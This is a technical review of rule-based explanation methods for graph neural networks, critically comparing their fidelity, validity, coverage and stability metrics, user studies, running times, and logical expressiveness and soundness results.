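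For GraphTrail's fuller display, the evaluator would list all the neighbourhoods that produce each tree in the training data, and count a concept as present only if some node's whole neighbourhood matches one of them. The score should be close to the concept-space fidelity of 73.90%, since a graph has the tree exactly when it has one of the neighbourhoods that produce it. Fidelity would be lost only on test molecules with neighbourhoods that never occurred in training. LogicXGNN's lead on Mutagenicity would then shrink from 15 points to about 7, and on BBBP GraphTrail would probably move ahead. The lists could be long, so the experiment should also record how much a user has to read in each case.

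## Coverage, validity, stability and user studies

Fidelity measures a rule's answers, but a person who reads the rule also has to make sense of its subgraphs. Geng and colleagues also score the subgraphs on validity, coverage and stability. Validity is the share of subgraphs that are real fragments. Coverage is the share of a class that the rule still gets right without its invalid subgraphs. Stability is the share of subgraphs that reappear when the whole experiment is repeated. LogicXGNN has the best or joint best score on all three, though its perfect validity follows from how the method works. None of these measures involves users. *GnnXemplar* includes a user study, but it recorded which format people preferred and didn't test what they understood.

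### Validity

Let $\Phi$ be the set of subgraphs in an explanation and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of valid fragments derived from the training data. Then

$$\mathrm{Validity} = \frac{|\Phi \cap \mathcal{F}|}{|\Phi|}$$

Suppose an explanation of a molecular dataset shows five subgraphs. Three of them (the nitro group, the amine group and the six-carbon ring) occur in the data, but the other two, which are rings that contain hydrogen, do not, so the explanation's validity is 60%.

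LogicXGNN scored 100% on Mutagenicity and BBBP. GLGExplainer scored 100% on Mutagenicity and produced no rules for BBBP. GraphTrail scored 61.90% ± 6.73 on Mutagenicity and 0% on BBBP.

The 61.90% is further evidence against the claim in the paper's introduction that for Mutagenicity "not a single explanation subgraph is chemically valid". The mean and spread are exactly what three runs would give if each showed seven subgraphs and four, five and four of them were valid, for a total of 13 out of 21.

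The 0% on BBBP supports the earlier explanation of GraphTrail's fidelity of exactly 50% there, that its subgraphs match no molecule.

GLGExplainer and LogicXGNN could only score 100% on validity, because both copy their subgraphs from training graphs. Geng and colleagues themselves describe validity as guaranteed for this reason. The measure can therefore reveal a fault in how an explainer draws its concepts, but it can't be used to rank explainers that copy their subgraphs. Fixing the GraphTrail function that puts atom types on the wrong atoms should raise GraphTrail's validity to 100% on both datasets without changing any rules.

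The definition also conflates being chemically possible with appearing in the dataset. A ring containing selenium is chemically ordinary, but it would count as invalid if no training molecule contained selenium. A data-entry error, such as a carbon with five bonds, would make an impossible fragment count as valid. In a dataset like IMDB, any small graph is a possible network of actors, so validity can only mean appearing in the dataset.

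### Coverage

Let $D_c$ be the test graphs of class $c$. Coverage is

$$\mathrm{Coverage}_c = \frac{|\{G \in D_c : \phi(G) \text{ is true}\}|}{|D_c|}$$

where $\phi(G)$ is true if the rule still predicts class $c$ for $G$ after the evaluator removes all invalid subgraphs from it.

Removing an impossible structure from a rule matters most when the rule negates it. Suppose the rule is $N \vee \neg X \Rightarrow \text{mutagenic}$, where $N$ is a nitro group and $X$ is an impossible ring. No molecule contains $X$, so $\neg X$ is always true and the rule covers all ten mutagens in a small test set. Removing $X$ leaves only $N$, and if six of the ten mutagens have a nitro group, coverage falls to 60%. Removing $X$ from $N \vee X$ changes nothing, because no molecule contains $X$. The paper doesn't explain how to treat $N \wedge X$. Dropping $X$ would make the rule true of more molecules, while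 counting $X$ as false would leave a rule that is never true.

| Dataset and class | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, class 0 | 6.11 ± 4.17 | 0.00 | 80.06 ± 3.19 |
| Mutagenicity, class 1 | 75.03 ± 7.12 | 78.48 ± 1.04 | 82.58 ± 1.35 |
| BBBP, class 0 | no rules | 0.00 | 47.86 ± 4.85 |
| BBBP, class 1 | no rules | 0.00 | 98.16 ± 0.57 |

An explainer can score high on validity but low on coverage. All of GLGExplainer's Mutagenicity subgraphs are valid, yet its rules cover only 6% of the mutagens (class 0). Geng and colleagues attribute the low coverage to unrepresentative subgraphs and to conflicts between the rules for different classes.

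GraphTrail's zeros for class 0 have a different cause. It produces a rule only for class 1 and assigns all other graphs to class 0 by default. The evaluators evidently gave no credit for these defaults, although the formula doesn't mention them. If defaults counted, GraphTrail's coverage of BBBP class 0 would be 100%, since a rule without valid subgraphs never assigns a molecule to class 1. On Mutagenicity, its data-grounded fidelity was 66%, which would be impossible if it had really been wrong about every mutagen.

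Denying this credit is reasonable, because a chemist learns little about a class from "none of the above". But LogicXGNN's rules also contain defaults. For example, its depth-3 rule for BBBP assigns a molecule to class 1 if the predicates $p_{38}$, $p_5$ and $p_{31}$ are all absent. The paper doesn't report how much of the 98.16% coverage comes from clauses that consist only of absences.

LogicXGNN is weakest on BBBP class 0, the molecules that do not cross the blood–brain barrier. The network puts roughly 95 test molecules in this class, and the rules miss about 50 of them. The rules are more reliable when they do predict class 0, where about 45 predictions would be right and about six wrong. A chemist who needs a molecule to stay out of the brain could therefore trust the answer "does not cross" nearly nine times in ten, but could not trust the answer "crosses".

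These figures also cast doubt on LogicXGNN's fidelity score for BBBP. All its subgraphs are valid, so none are removed, and its coverage of a class should equal the share of that class it gets right. With balanced weights, data-grounded fidelity is the average of those shares. For Mutagenicity the average is 81.3%, and the published fidelity is 81.4%. For BBBP the average is 73.0%, but the published fidelity is 85.3%. Weighting the two coverages by class size gives a much closer figure, about 86.5%. LogicXGNN's score on BBBP therefore appears to be an ordinary percentage, and GraphTrail's 50% a balanced one. LogicXGNN's lead would be 23 points instead of 35 on the balanced scale, and 8 points on the ordinary scale, where GraphTrail gets about 77%. The mismatch could also mean that the researchers tested predicates differently when they measured coverage.

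Coverage, like any measure computed on one class at a time, does not count the graphs a rule wrongly includes. The rule "contains a carbon atom, therefore mutagenic" would cover almost every mutagen with a valid subgraph. Its coverage of the other class would be close to zero, so coverage is informative only when both classes are considered together.

### The same words for other measures

When Geng and colleagues display the five most common subgraphs of a predicate, they use "coverage" in a second sense, to mean the share of the predicate's instances that contain a given subgraph. If 200 molecules have the predicate and 50 of them contain a certain subgraph, that subgraph's coverage is 25%. This measures how typical the subgraph is, not whether the rule predicts correctly.

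*View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced GVEX, a system that explains a class in two layers and lets the user set the coverage. The lower layer contains a subgraph from each graph that the network assigns to the class. The network must assign the subgraph alone to the same class and the rest of the graph to a different one. The upper layer is a small set of patterns that summarise these subgraphs. The user sets a minimum and maximum for the total number of nodes in the class's explanation subgraphs, and an explanation "properly covers" the class if the total falls in that range.

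The patterns must match every node in the subgraphs, but they may miss edges. In one example with a limit of 15 nodes, a nitro pattern matches nine atoms in three groups and a carbon ring matches the other six. The patterns miss three bonds, presumably the ones that attach the nitro groups to the ring. On Mutagenicity, the patterns missed between 1.4% and 2.1% of the edges, and the share rose with the size limit. Patterns can therefore cover every node and still lose the information that a nitro group sits on an aromatic ring, which makes it a recognised toxic structure. Covering every node also doesn't make a pattern specific to a class. In the main illustration by Chen and colleagues, two patterns from the explanation of non-mutagens were known toxic structures.

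"Validity" has another meaning in research on counterfactual explanations, where it is usually the share of graphs for which the method finds a small change to the graph that alters the network's prediction. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports a validity of 0.81 on BBBP with an average of three edits. That figure is not comparable with LogicXGNN's 100% on the same dataset.

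The definition of "stability" also varies. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) defines it as the difference between an explainer's fidelity at one explanation size and its average fidelity over all sizes. By this definition, an explainer with a smaller difference is more stable, even if its subgraphs change completely from run to run.

### Stability

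For LogicXGNN and its rivals, stability concerns the subgraphs. If $S_i$ is the set of subgraphs from run $i$, then over three runs

$$\mathrm{Stability} = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2 \cap S_3|}{\text{size of the largest } S_i}$$

If three runs produce the subgraphs {A, B, C, D, E}, {A, B, C, F} and {A, B, E, G}, only A and B occur in all three. The largest run has five subgraphs, so stability is 2/5, or 40%. C and E each occur in only two runs, so they do not count toward the score.

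| Method | Mutagenicity | BBBP |
|---|---|---|
| GLGExplainer | 40.00% | no rules |
| GraphTrail | 37.50% | 20.00% |
| LogicXGNN | 66.67% | 60.00% |

Each score is a single fraction with a small denominator. GraphTrail's 37.5% could be three subgraphs out of eight, and LogicXGNN's 60% could be three out of five or six out of ten. One more shared subgraph would move a score by roughly 10 or 20 points, so GLGExplainer's lead over GraphTrail on Mutagenicity is too small to show that it performs better. LogicXGNN's lead is larger and appears on both datasets.

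The formula is sensitive to the number of runs. If every subgraph had an independent 80% chance of reappearing in each of the other runs, stability would be about 64% with three runs and 13% with ten. The formula also requires exact matches, so a nitro group in one run and a nitro group with one extra carbon in the next count as different, although a chemist would consider them the same explanation.

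Stability also depends on the length of the rules. LogicXGNN's stability was almost perfect with three concepts per class, so Geng and colleagues switched to five or six to make the test harder. This counts in their favour, because it lowered their own method's score. But they don't report the other methods' scores with three concepts, so it is unclear whether LogicXGNN's lead would be larger or smaller there.

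The most serious problem is that each random seed also produced a newly trained network. LogicXGNN is deterministic, so its rules are 100% stable when the network and data stay the same. The one-third shortfall in stability on Mutagenicity must therefore come from differences between the networks or their training data. If two networks have learned different patterns, a faithful explainer should describe them differently. High stability doesn't establish faithfulness either, since an explainer that ignored the network and always displayed a nitro group would be perfectly stable.

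GraphTrail's and GLGExplainer's scores reflect both this effect and the explainers' own randomness. To separate the two, an evaluator could run each explainer several times on one fixed network, then once on each of several retrained networks. Any variation in the first test would come from the explainer. If variation appeared only in the second, the evaluator would also need to check whether the networks' predictions differed.

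Stable subgraphs can also be useless. GraphTrail's stability of 20% on BBBP means that at least one subgraph appeared in all three runs. Since none of its BBBP subgraphs was valid in the main experiment, the repeated one was probably a structure that no molecule contains. A single carbon atom would score 100% on both validity and stability without explaining anything.

### Reasons for leaving users out

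Geng and colleagues give three reasons for not running a user study. Judging a biochemical explanation takes expertise, and qualified participants are scarce and expensive. Laypeople may find an explanation clear even when it is chemically wrong. Results also depend on the participants, study design and evaluation criteria, so they are hard to reproduce.

The first two are good reasons not to ask laypeople about molecules, but they don't rule out a small study with chemists. They also don't apply to BAMultiShapes, where anyone can learn to recognise a house or a wheel. Variability is a greater worry for opinions than for tasks with a right answer, such as predicting the network's output from the rule.

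The three replacement measures don't test whether anyone can use the explanation. Data-grounded fidelity comes closer, but in that test a program applies the rule, without error. LogicXGNN's printed rule for IMDB has clauses with ten conditions. If a rule had 81% fidelity and people misapplied it on one graph in ten, equally often whether or not it agreed with the network, their answers would match the network's about 75% of the time.

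### Exemplars and written rules

*GnnXemplar*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, argues that people understand text better than drawings of large graphs. The method explains networks that classify the nodes of one large graph, such as the papers in a citation network. In such a graph, a node can have hundreds or thousands of others within two steps.

It begins by choosing *exemplars*, typical nodes that stand for many others. The idea comes from a psychological theory that people categorise a new object by comparing it with examples they remember. For each training node, the method lists the five nodes with the closest embeddings among those the network puts in the same class. A node represents every training node whose list it is on, so a node on 40 lists in a class of 200 training nodes represents 20% of the class. The method first picks the node that represents the most others, then repeatedly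 adds the node that represents the most remaining ones, and stops when 95% are represented. The paper also calls this share coverage. For any number of exemplars, this procedure is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

A language model then receives descriptions of 50 nodes that an exemplar represents and 50 that it does not. It writes a short program to tell the two groups apart, receives a list of the program's mistakes, and revises the program for up to five rounds. The rule for a class joins the programs of its exemplars with "or", and the model translates the result into English.

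Fidelity was between 78% and 93% on eight datasets. Three explainers designed for whole graphs reached at most 56%, and GLGExplainer either found no formula or ran out of memory on six of the eight. In a network of users on a question-and-answer site, inactive users mostly connect to active ones, but according to one rule they were surrounded by other inactive users. The researchers checked the neural network and found that it had misclassified many of those neighbours as inactive.

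Written rules can also be hard to apply to actual data. To identify papers on rule learning, one program gives a paper 0.5 points for a phrase such as "hypothesis space", 0.3 if more than 80% of the directly linked papers belong to the class, and 0.2 if the same is true two links away. A paper needs 0.5 points to be assigned to the class. The English version replaces the thresholds with "a large majority", which a reader might take to mean 60%. The published fidelity was calculated for the formula, so it doesn't measure how well a reader could reproduce the network's predictions from the English version. The rule also relies on the classes the network predicts for neighbouring papers, so nobody can apply that part without running the network.

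### What sixty people preferred

The user study had 60 participants, all with a background in computer science or engineering and at least basic knowledge of machine learning. Some were researchers who work on graphs. Each participant answered five questions. Each question showed an explanation of one class both as text and as one or more subgraphs, and the participant chose the more helpful format.

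| Question | Dataset | Preferred text | Preferred subgraph | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Citation network | 43 | 17 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | Question-and-answer site | 41 | 19 | 0.0031 |
| 3 | Question-and-answer site | 36 | 24 | 0.0775 |
| 4 | Synthetic graph with houses | 42 | 18 | 0.0013 |
| 5 | Synthetic graph with houses | 38 | 22 | 0.0259 |

Participants chose text over subgraphs in 200 of the 300 comparisons. Each person made five comparisons, and treating these as independent overstates the evidence, so the researchers also counted people. Forty-five people chose text more often and 15 chose subgraphs more often, a split that is very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001). An appendix gives the total as 275 comparisons, which would fit 55 participants, but the published counts add up to 300.

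The researchers generated the text without node features because they wanted to compare formats rather than content, and a drawing can't show a vector of 128 numbers. This made the comparison with subgraphs fair, but participants never judged the keyword rules that the method normally produces.

The study supports only the conclusion that people with technical training prefer a sentence to a drawing of a large graph. The instructions said that there were no right or wrong answers, and no question checked whether participants understood the explanation or could use it. They might have been just as likely to prefer a fluent sentence that misdescribed the network. The answer page also listed whether the explanation would generalise to all nodes of the class as a criterion, which may have favoured text because a statement looks more general than an example.

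The result also seems unlikely to carry over to molecules. Question 3 used a small, simple subgraph to check that people weren't picking text out of habit, and the preference for text was weakest there. A nitro group is even smaller, and chemists read structural drawings every day.

An earlier study, *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021), came closer to testing how people reason with an explanation. Participants saw a graph, the subgraph that explained its prediction, and two versions of that subgraph with a part removed, along with the network's prediction for each. They rated how well the subgraph reproduced the original prediction and how important each removed part was. Participants still only gave ratings, and they were shown the network's predictions rather than asked to work them out.

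To test understanding, a study could give chemists a rule with its subgraphs or grounding rules, hide the network's output, and ask them to use the rule to predict the network's class for new molecules. The share of matches would measure the explanation's fidelity when people apply it, and a gap between this share and data-grounded fidelity would show how much is lost when people read the rule. A second task could show chemists pairs of molecules that differ in one chemical group and ask whether the network's prediction changes.

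## Trade-offs among rule explainers

GLGExplainer, GraphTrail and LogicXGNN build their rules from subgraphs. The *iterated decision tree*, introduced in *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks* (Pluska, Welke and colleagues, 2024), builds its rules from counts and shares, such as "more than half of this atom's neighbours are oxygen".

| Method | Source of concepts | Form of the rules | What the user sees | What the rule search optimises |
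|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLGExplainer | Clusters of local explanations | An "or" of "ands" for each class | One subgraph per cluster | Agreement between a small neural network and the GNN, plus tight clusters |
| GraphTrail | Computation trees with high Shapley values | One formula with "and", "or", "not" and XOR, plus a default class | One neighbourhood per tree | Agreement between the formula and the GNN, with a penalty for length |
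| LogicXGNN | Neighbourhood shapes with thresholds on embeddings | A decision tree, written as an "or" of "ands" for each class | Common subgraphs and grounding rules | Prediction of the class from predicates, on graphs that the GNN gets right |
| Iterated decision tree | Counts and shares of nodes with a property | A stack of decision trees | The formulas themselves | Prediction of the GNN's embeddings layer by layer, then of its output class |

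The three subgraph methods show users subgraphs that were never tested during the search for the class rule. An iterated decision tree avoids this gap because its formulas are both the concepts and the explanation. Anyone can check these formulas by counting, but they can nest one count inside another, and they agree less closely with the network.

### Longer rules and more exceptions

A decision tree of depth $d$ applies at most $d$ tests to a graph and has at most $2^d$ leaves. LogicXGNN turns every leaf into a clause, so its rules can have up to 4 clauses at depth 2 and 1,024 at depth 10. Geng and colleagues plotted fidelity against depth and concluded that simple rules reach relatively high fidelity, so users can give up a little fidelity for a shorter rule. The paper's main illustration for Mutagenicity uses depth 2 for readability, but the 81% fidelity comes from whichever depth scored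 best, so it may not be the fidelity of the rule shown.

The published rules show how size grows in practice. A predicate is idle if the tree tests it but both answers lead to the same class.

| Dataset | Depth | Predicates | Clauses, both classes | Idle predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Mutagenicity | 3 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| BBBP | 3 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| BAMultiShapes | 5 | 15 | 18 | 1 |
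| IMDB | 10 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

Removing idle predicates shortens a rule without changing any prediction. The BBBP rule for molecules that do not cross the blood–brain barrier has six clauses in the paper, which reduce to

$$\big(\neg p_{38} \wedge (p_5 \vee p_{31})\big) \vee \big(p_{38} \wedge (p_{61} \vee p_{20})\big)$$

Cutting the depth changes predictions, because deeper levels add exceptions. In the depth-2 rule for Mutagenicity, a molecule with $p_2$ is mutagenic unless it also has $p_{38}$. At depth 3, a molecule with both is still mutagenic if it has $p_{17}$, and a molecule with $p_2$ but not $p_{38}$ is not mutagenic if it has $p_{64}$. The shorter rule is easier to remember, but a chemist who saw only that rule might conclude that $p_{38}$ always cancels the effect of $p_2$, and so misjudge the molecules that also have $p_{17}$.

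The depth-10 rule for IMDB looks much worse than it is. A user who opens the appendix finds eleven clauses, some with ten conditions, and a few misprints in the rule for class 1. Since class 1 must be the complement of class 0, the whole rule amounts to a short list that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first line that applies:

1. If the graph has $p_0$, it is in class 0.
2. If it has $p_{274}$, $p_{267}$ or $p_{268}$, it is in class 1.
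3. If it has $p_{16}$, it is in class 0.
4. If it has $p_{270}$, $p_{276}$, $p_{333}$, $p_{278}$ or $p_{282}$, it is in class 1.
5. Otherwise it is in class 0.

The same rule has 65 literals when written as an "or" of "ands", because each clause has to repeat all the absences that lead to it. Geng and colleagues prefer that form for its readability, which is reasonable for two or three predicates, but a list is much easier to follow for a long chain of questions.

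Applying the list is still hard work. The actors have no features, so each predicate is a neighbourhood shape combined with a pattern of embedding thresholds. For an average network of 20 actors, the user would have to check 20 neighbourhoods against ten predicates to reach line 5, or about 200 comparisons. The user would then assign class 0 because of what the network lacks, without learning what films in class 0 have in common.

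### Default answers, silence and conflict

In a two-class task, having rules for both classes is less of an advantage than it sounds. Geng and colleagues criticise GraphTrail for producing a rule for only one class, and present LogicXGNN's rules for both as a stricter achievement. But a decision tree gives every graph exactly one class, so LogicXGNN's rule for class 1 is the negation of its rule for class 0, and replacing it with "otherwise class 1" would lose no information. Negating GraphTrail's formula would likewise give a rule for the other class.

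A second rule helps readers only if it describes the class in positive terms. In the BBBP example, molecules that cross the barrier satisfy one of two clauses:

$$(\neg p_{38} \wedge \neg p_5 \wedge \neg p_{31}) \vee (p_{38} \wedge \neg p_{61} \wedge \neg p_{20})$$

The left clause is effectively a default. The right clause requires $p_{38}$, but that predicate also appears in the rule for molecules that do not cross. Neither clause specifies a structure typical of molecules that cross.

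GLGExplainer learns a separate rule for each class, and the rules do not have to be complements, so a graph can match none of them or match rules for different classes. Returning no class is useful when the data changes. If a company moves from small organic molecules to a new family of compounds, an explainer that stops returning a class gives users a warning, while one with a default class does not. A tree could also return no class if its developers allowed this at leaves that few training graphs reached. Users would then need to know how often the tree returns a class as well as how often it is right.

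Conflicts have fewer advantages, though some are easy to resolve. When the subgraph for one class is part of the subgraph for the other, as in GLGExplainer's rules for Mutagenicity, checking for the larger subgraph first and using the other rule only if it is missing would resolve the conflict. The second rule would then include an unstated "and not the larger subgraph", so the explainer would have to show the order too.

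### Presence, counts and shares

The subgraph methods record only whether a concept is present. This can miss differences between molecules such as propane-1,3-diol and butane-1,4-diol. Ignoring hydrogens, these are chains of three and four carbons with an oxygen at each end: O–C–C–C–O and O–C–C–C–C–O. The GCN layer from the start, with carbon in place of nitrogen, gives their atoms three different embeddings.

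| Atom | Embedding | Number in propanediol | Number in butanediol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen at the end | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | 2 |
| Carbon next to an oxygen | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Carbon between two carbons | (0, 3) | 1 | 2 |

Mean pooling gives (0.20, 2.00) for propanediol and (0.17, 2.17) for butanediol, so a network that predicts class 1 when the second number exceeds 2.1 puts them in different classes. But all three kinds of atom occur in both molecules, so both have the same one-layer computation trees and the same LogicXGNN predicates. Any rule based on which predicates are present, however long, must give both molecules the same class.

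With more layers, the same thing happens in longer molecules, such as chains of seven and eight carbons with an oxygen at each end for a three-layer network. A rule that required a chain of four carbons could separate the original pair, but no atom's one-step neighbourhood contains such a chain, so neither GraphTrail nor LogicXGNN would form that concept for a one-layer network.

The condition "at least two carbons between carbons" separates the diols, but counts don't match mean pooling either. Every atom in a ring of six carbons has the same embedding as every atom in a ring of twelve, so the rings have the same mean embedding and the network must give them the same class. A rule that requires at least seven carbons between carbons would separate them. A condition for mean pooling should use the share of atoms instead. Carbons between carbons make up a fifth of the atoms in propanediol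 and a third in butanediol, so "more than a quarter of the atoms" separates the diols and treats the two rings alike.

Pluska and colleagues include conditions on both counts and shares of neighbours in their trees. They proved that conditions on shares can express properties that first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "some" and "all") cannot, even with counting. The trees still cannot express some comparisons that a GNN can compute, such as "more red neighbours than blue ones".

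Conditions that count features suit networks with sum pooling, and conditions that check whether a feature is present suit networks with maximum pooling, so an explainer would ideally choose its conditions to match the network. But rules based on counts are harder to read. A chemist can see at a glance whether a molecule has a nitro group, but has to count every atom to apply a threshold of 25%.

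### Is LogicXGNN 10 to 100 times faster?

Geng and colleagues report that LogicXGNN runs 10 to 100 times faster than existing methods. The table lists their average running times, converted to minutes, with a separate comparison for each baseline.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN | Speed-up over GLGExplainer | Speed-up over GraphTrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 5.2 | 42 | 0.3 | 16 times | 127 times |
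| BBBP | 6.0 | 94 | 2.3 | 2.6 times | 40 times |
| Mutagenicity | 12.2 | 334 | 10.2 | 1.2 times | 33 times |
| NCI1 | 14.7 | 401 | 7.3 | 2.0 times | 55 times |
| IMDB | 5.5 | 18 | 0.3 | 17 times | 54 times |

The claim about LogicXGNN's speed is accurate for GraphTrail, which took more than five and a half hours on Mutagenicity while LogicXGNN took ten minutes. It is wrong for GLGExplainer on all three molecular datasets. On Mutagenicity, LogicXGNN and GLGExplainer differ by only two minutes, and LogicXGNN's time varied by almost as much between seeds. The speed-ups on BAMultiShapes and IMDB are approximate because the paper rounds LogicXGNN's times there to the nearest ten seconds.

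GraphTrail is probably slow because it has to score many sets of trees, and perhaps also because of its formula search. Geng and colleagues blame repeated passes through the network, but GraphTrail's developers say it stores each tree's embedding and repeats only the pooling step.

On the three large collections of social networks, where both baselines ran out of time, LogicXGNN needed only four processor cores.

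| Dataset | Graphs | Nodes in the largest graph | Minutes | Seconds per graph | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 203,088 | 197 | 67 | 0.02 | 36–37 |
| Twitch | 127,094 | 452 | 121 | 0.06 | 69–70 |
| GitHub | 12,725 | 957 | 203 | 0.96 | 65–85 |

LogicXGNN took the longest on GitHub, the dataset with the fewest graphs. It hashes the neighbourhood of every node, and in a dense social network a few steps can reach hundreds of people, so the size of the neighbourhoods matters more than the number of graphs. It uses 85 GB of memory, more than most personal computers have, though the paper calls its memory use "low and stable".

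The paper's analysis of running time leaves out a step that could make the algorithm far slower than the analysis suggests. To find the orbits for its grounding rules, the published algorithm lists every automorphism of a neighbourhood. A centre with 20 unconnected neighbours has 20! automorphisms, about 2.4 billion billion. Standard software can find orbits without listing them all, and the program presumably does something similar or skips the step for such neighbourhoods.

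How much speed matters depends on the use. Six hours is acceptable for explaining one finished network, but not for a team that retrains its network every day or wants to repeat the explanation with ten random seeds. A method that times out is unusable in either case. GraphTrail-S, the version that samples the training graphs, might have finished on the large datasets, but the comparison doesn't mention it.

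### What message passing can express in logic

All the fidelity scores so far come from samples of graphs. Other researchers study what can be proved about every possible graph. Their work starts from *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020), which identified the logical rules that a message-passing network can match exactly.

Their answer is *graded modal logic*. A formula in this logic is a test on one node, and there are only a few ways to build one. It can check the node's own type, combine tests with "not" and "and", or require that at least $n$ neighbours pass a test. For example, the nitrogen of a nitro group passes

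$$\mathrm{Nitrogen}(x) \wedge \exists^{\ge 2} y\,\big(\mathrm{Edge}(x,y) \wedge \mathrm{Oxygen}(y)\big)$$

which means "$x$ is a nitrogen and has at least two oxygen neighbours". Every step in a formula has to follow an edge, so the logic can't refer to a node somewhere else in the graph.

To show that a network can compute any such formula, Barceló and colleagues give each part of the formula its own entry in the embedding, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Let $n_O$ be the number of oxygen neighbours, and let $b$ be 1 if the atom is a nitrogen and 0 otherwise. One layer computes $a = \min(1, \max(0, n_O - 1))$, which is 1 if there are at least two oxygens. The next layer computes $\min(1, \max(0, a + b - 1))$, which is 1 only if both $a$ and $b$ are. A longer formula requires only more layers and entries.

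The converse is harder to prove and more useful here. If a message-passing network matches a first-order rule on every node of every graph, then graded modal logic can express that rule, whatever aggregation and update functions the network uses. Graded modal logic cannot express "this atom is in a six-carbon ring", so no such network can compute it exactly, which agrees with the earlier argument from computation trees. The theorem could be used to filter concepts. If an explainer names a concept outside this logic, that concept is a pattern in the data that the network can at best approximate.

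The result covers tests on nodes, so it applies to the concepts in a rule but not directly to class rules for whole graphs. It also describes what some network could compute, and a trained network need not follow any first-order rule.

Adding a summary of the whole graph to every layer makes graph neural networks more powerful. Barceló and colleagues proved that networks with this addition can compute every formula of C², a logic with two variables and counting whose formulas can refer to distant nodes. Hauke and Wałęga's *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Can Express Logical Classifiers Beyond the Logic C2* shows that they can express more than C², which settles a question left open in 2020.

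The type of aggregation also matters. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (Schönherr and Lutz, 2025) matches each type to a logic for graphs up to a fixed size.

| Aggregation | Matching logic | A typical condition |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Modal logic | Some neighbour is an oxygen |
| Mean | Ratio modal logic | At least a third of the neighbours are oxygens |
| Sum | Graded modal logic | At least two neighbours are oxygens |

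Mean aggregation is more expressive than maximum in this setting. But it becomes the weakest of the three if one network has to work for graphs of every size and its functions are continuous with a threshold at the end. A network with mean aggregation can then still compute "some neighbour is an oxygen" by checking whether the share of oxygens is above zero, but it can't compute conditions that nest "all" inside "some", such as "some neighbour has only oxygen neighbours".

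### Rules that hold on every graph

A rule is *sound* for a network if the network agrees with every conclusion the rule draws, on any data at all. If $T_r(D)$ is the set of facts that rule $r$ derives from dataset $D$, and $T_N(D)$ is the set that network $N$ predicts, soundness means

$$T_r(D) \subseteq T_N(D) \quad \text{for every } D$$

A *sound* rule may apply to very few cases, but whenever it applies, the network gives the answer that the rule derives. Conversely, a *complete* rule or set of rules derives everything the network predicts. Fidelity tests both directions, but only on a sample.

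Most of this work uses networks that predict missing facts in *knowledge graphs*, whose nodes are things such as people and universities and whose edges are relationships between them. An invented example with atoms shows when a rule can be proved sound. Suppose a one-layer network with sum aggregation gives each atom one point if it is a nitrogen and two points for every oxygen neighbour, and puts it in class A if it has at least three points. To check the rule "a nitrogen with an oxygen neighbour is in class A", we only need to run the network on the smallest graph that fits, N–O. The nitrogen gets three points. No weight is negative, so extra atoms cannot lower its score, and the rule is sound.

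Now suppose each carbon neighbour subtracts one point from the score. A nitrogen with one oxygen and one carbon then scores only two, so the rule is unsound. No other negation-free rule for class A can be sound either, because attaching enough carbons always brings the score below three. Soundness covers every possible graph, including those in which atoms have more neighbours than real atoms can. A proof restricted to graphs that respect the number of bonds each atom can form would be more useful to chemists.

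Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, turned both arguments into tests for networks with sum aggregation. One test traces the signs of the weights through the layers to find outputs that cannot fall when facts are added. For these outputs, running the network on a few small datasets is enough to check a rule. The other test looks for outputs that added facts can lower without limit. Finding such an output proves that it has no sound rule in Datalog, the negation-free language they use.

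The experiments used networks trained with ten random seeds on standard benchmarks and on data enriched with the consequences of known rules. No output of any network trained in the ordinary way had sound rules, even when accuracy was close to perfect. The networks reproduced the effects of a rule such as "if $x$ is related to $y$, then $y$ is related to $x$" on the test data without following it in general. Setting small weights to zero during training produced more sound rules, but accuracy fell as the cutoff rose.

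Networks without negative weights are easier to analyse. According to Morris and colleagues, earlier work had extracted sound and complete rules from such networks when they use maximum or sum aggregation. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks without negative weights that use mean aggregation and found that very few simple rules can be sound.

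The reason is that other neighbours dilute the effect of an oxygen. If the atom example used the share of oxygen neighbours instead of their number, a nitrogen would score one point plus twice that share. If the rule "a nitrogen with an oxygen neighbour" is sound, it must hold even for a nitrogen with one oxygen and a million carbons, which scores barely more than one. Since the number of carbons has no limit, the threshold can be no higher than one, so every nitrogen is in class A, even without an oxygen neighbour. This assumes that a score equal to the threshold is enough. If the score had to exceed the threshold, a threshold of one would admit only nitrogens with an oxygen neighbour. For networks where equalling the threshold is enough, Morris and Horrocks proved more generally that any sound rule of this type follows from simpler sound rules that depend only on the node's own type and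 the kinds of edge it has, not on the nodes at the other end.

The experiments compared ordinary mean-aggregation networks with ones restricted to non-negative weights. The table gives averages over five seeds for five of the seven datasets. The number of rules depends partly on how far the researchers could search, since on FB237v1 they tried only rules with a single condition.

| Dataset | Accuracy, any weights | Accuracy, no negative weights | Sound simple rules |
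|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM (university records) | 97.1% | 91.5% | 11.6 |
| WN-sym (enriched with symmetric relations) | 99.4% | 100% | 0.4 |
| WN-hier_nmhier (partly built from rules with negation) | 86.2% | 71.6% | 53.6 |
| FB237v1 | 68.7% | 71.8% | 136 |
| NELLv1 | 75.2% | 93.4% | 1 |

Restricting a network to non-negative weights often leaves accuracy unchanged and sometimes improves it, but lowers it sharply where the data involves negation. It would also lower accuracy on BAMultiShapes, because a network with sum aggregation, sum pooling and no negative weights can't learn "exactly two shapes". Adding a third shape could never lower its score.

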